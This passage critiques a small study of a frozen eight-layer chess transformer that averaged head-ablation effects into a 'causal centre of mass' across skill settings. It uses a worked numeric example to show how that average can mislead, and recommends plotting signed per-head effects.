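A second small study, *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026), varied the skill setting of an eight-layer network without changing its weights. It removed every attention head in turn and used the sizes of the changes in a move's logit to find the average depth at which the heads act. If |Δ| is the size of the change from removing a head, and ℓ is the head's layer, this "causal centre of mass" is

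Σ ℓ |Δ| / Σ |Δ|

For knight forks, the centre moved to deeper layers as the skill setting rose. The title describes this as recruiting deeper layers, but the centre is an average and can move for other reasons. Suppose a head in layer 5 has an effect of 3 and a head in layer 7 has an effect of 1, so the centre is 22 / 4 = 5.5. If the first effect falls to 1, the centre rises to 6 although the deeper head's effect has not changed. The absolute values also hide whether a head supports or opposes the fork, the distinction that changed the interpretation of the head in Maia-3. Plotting each head's signed effect at each skill level would separate these cases.
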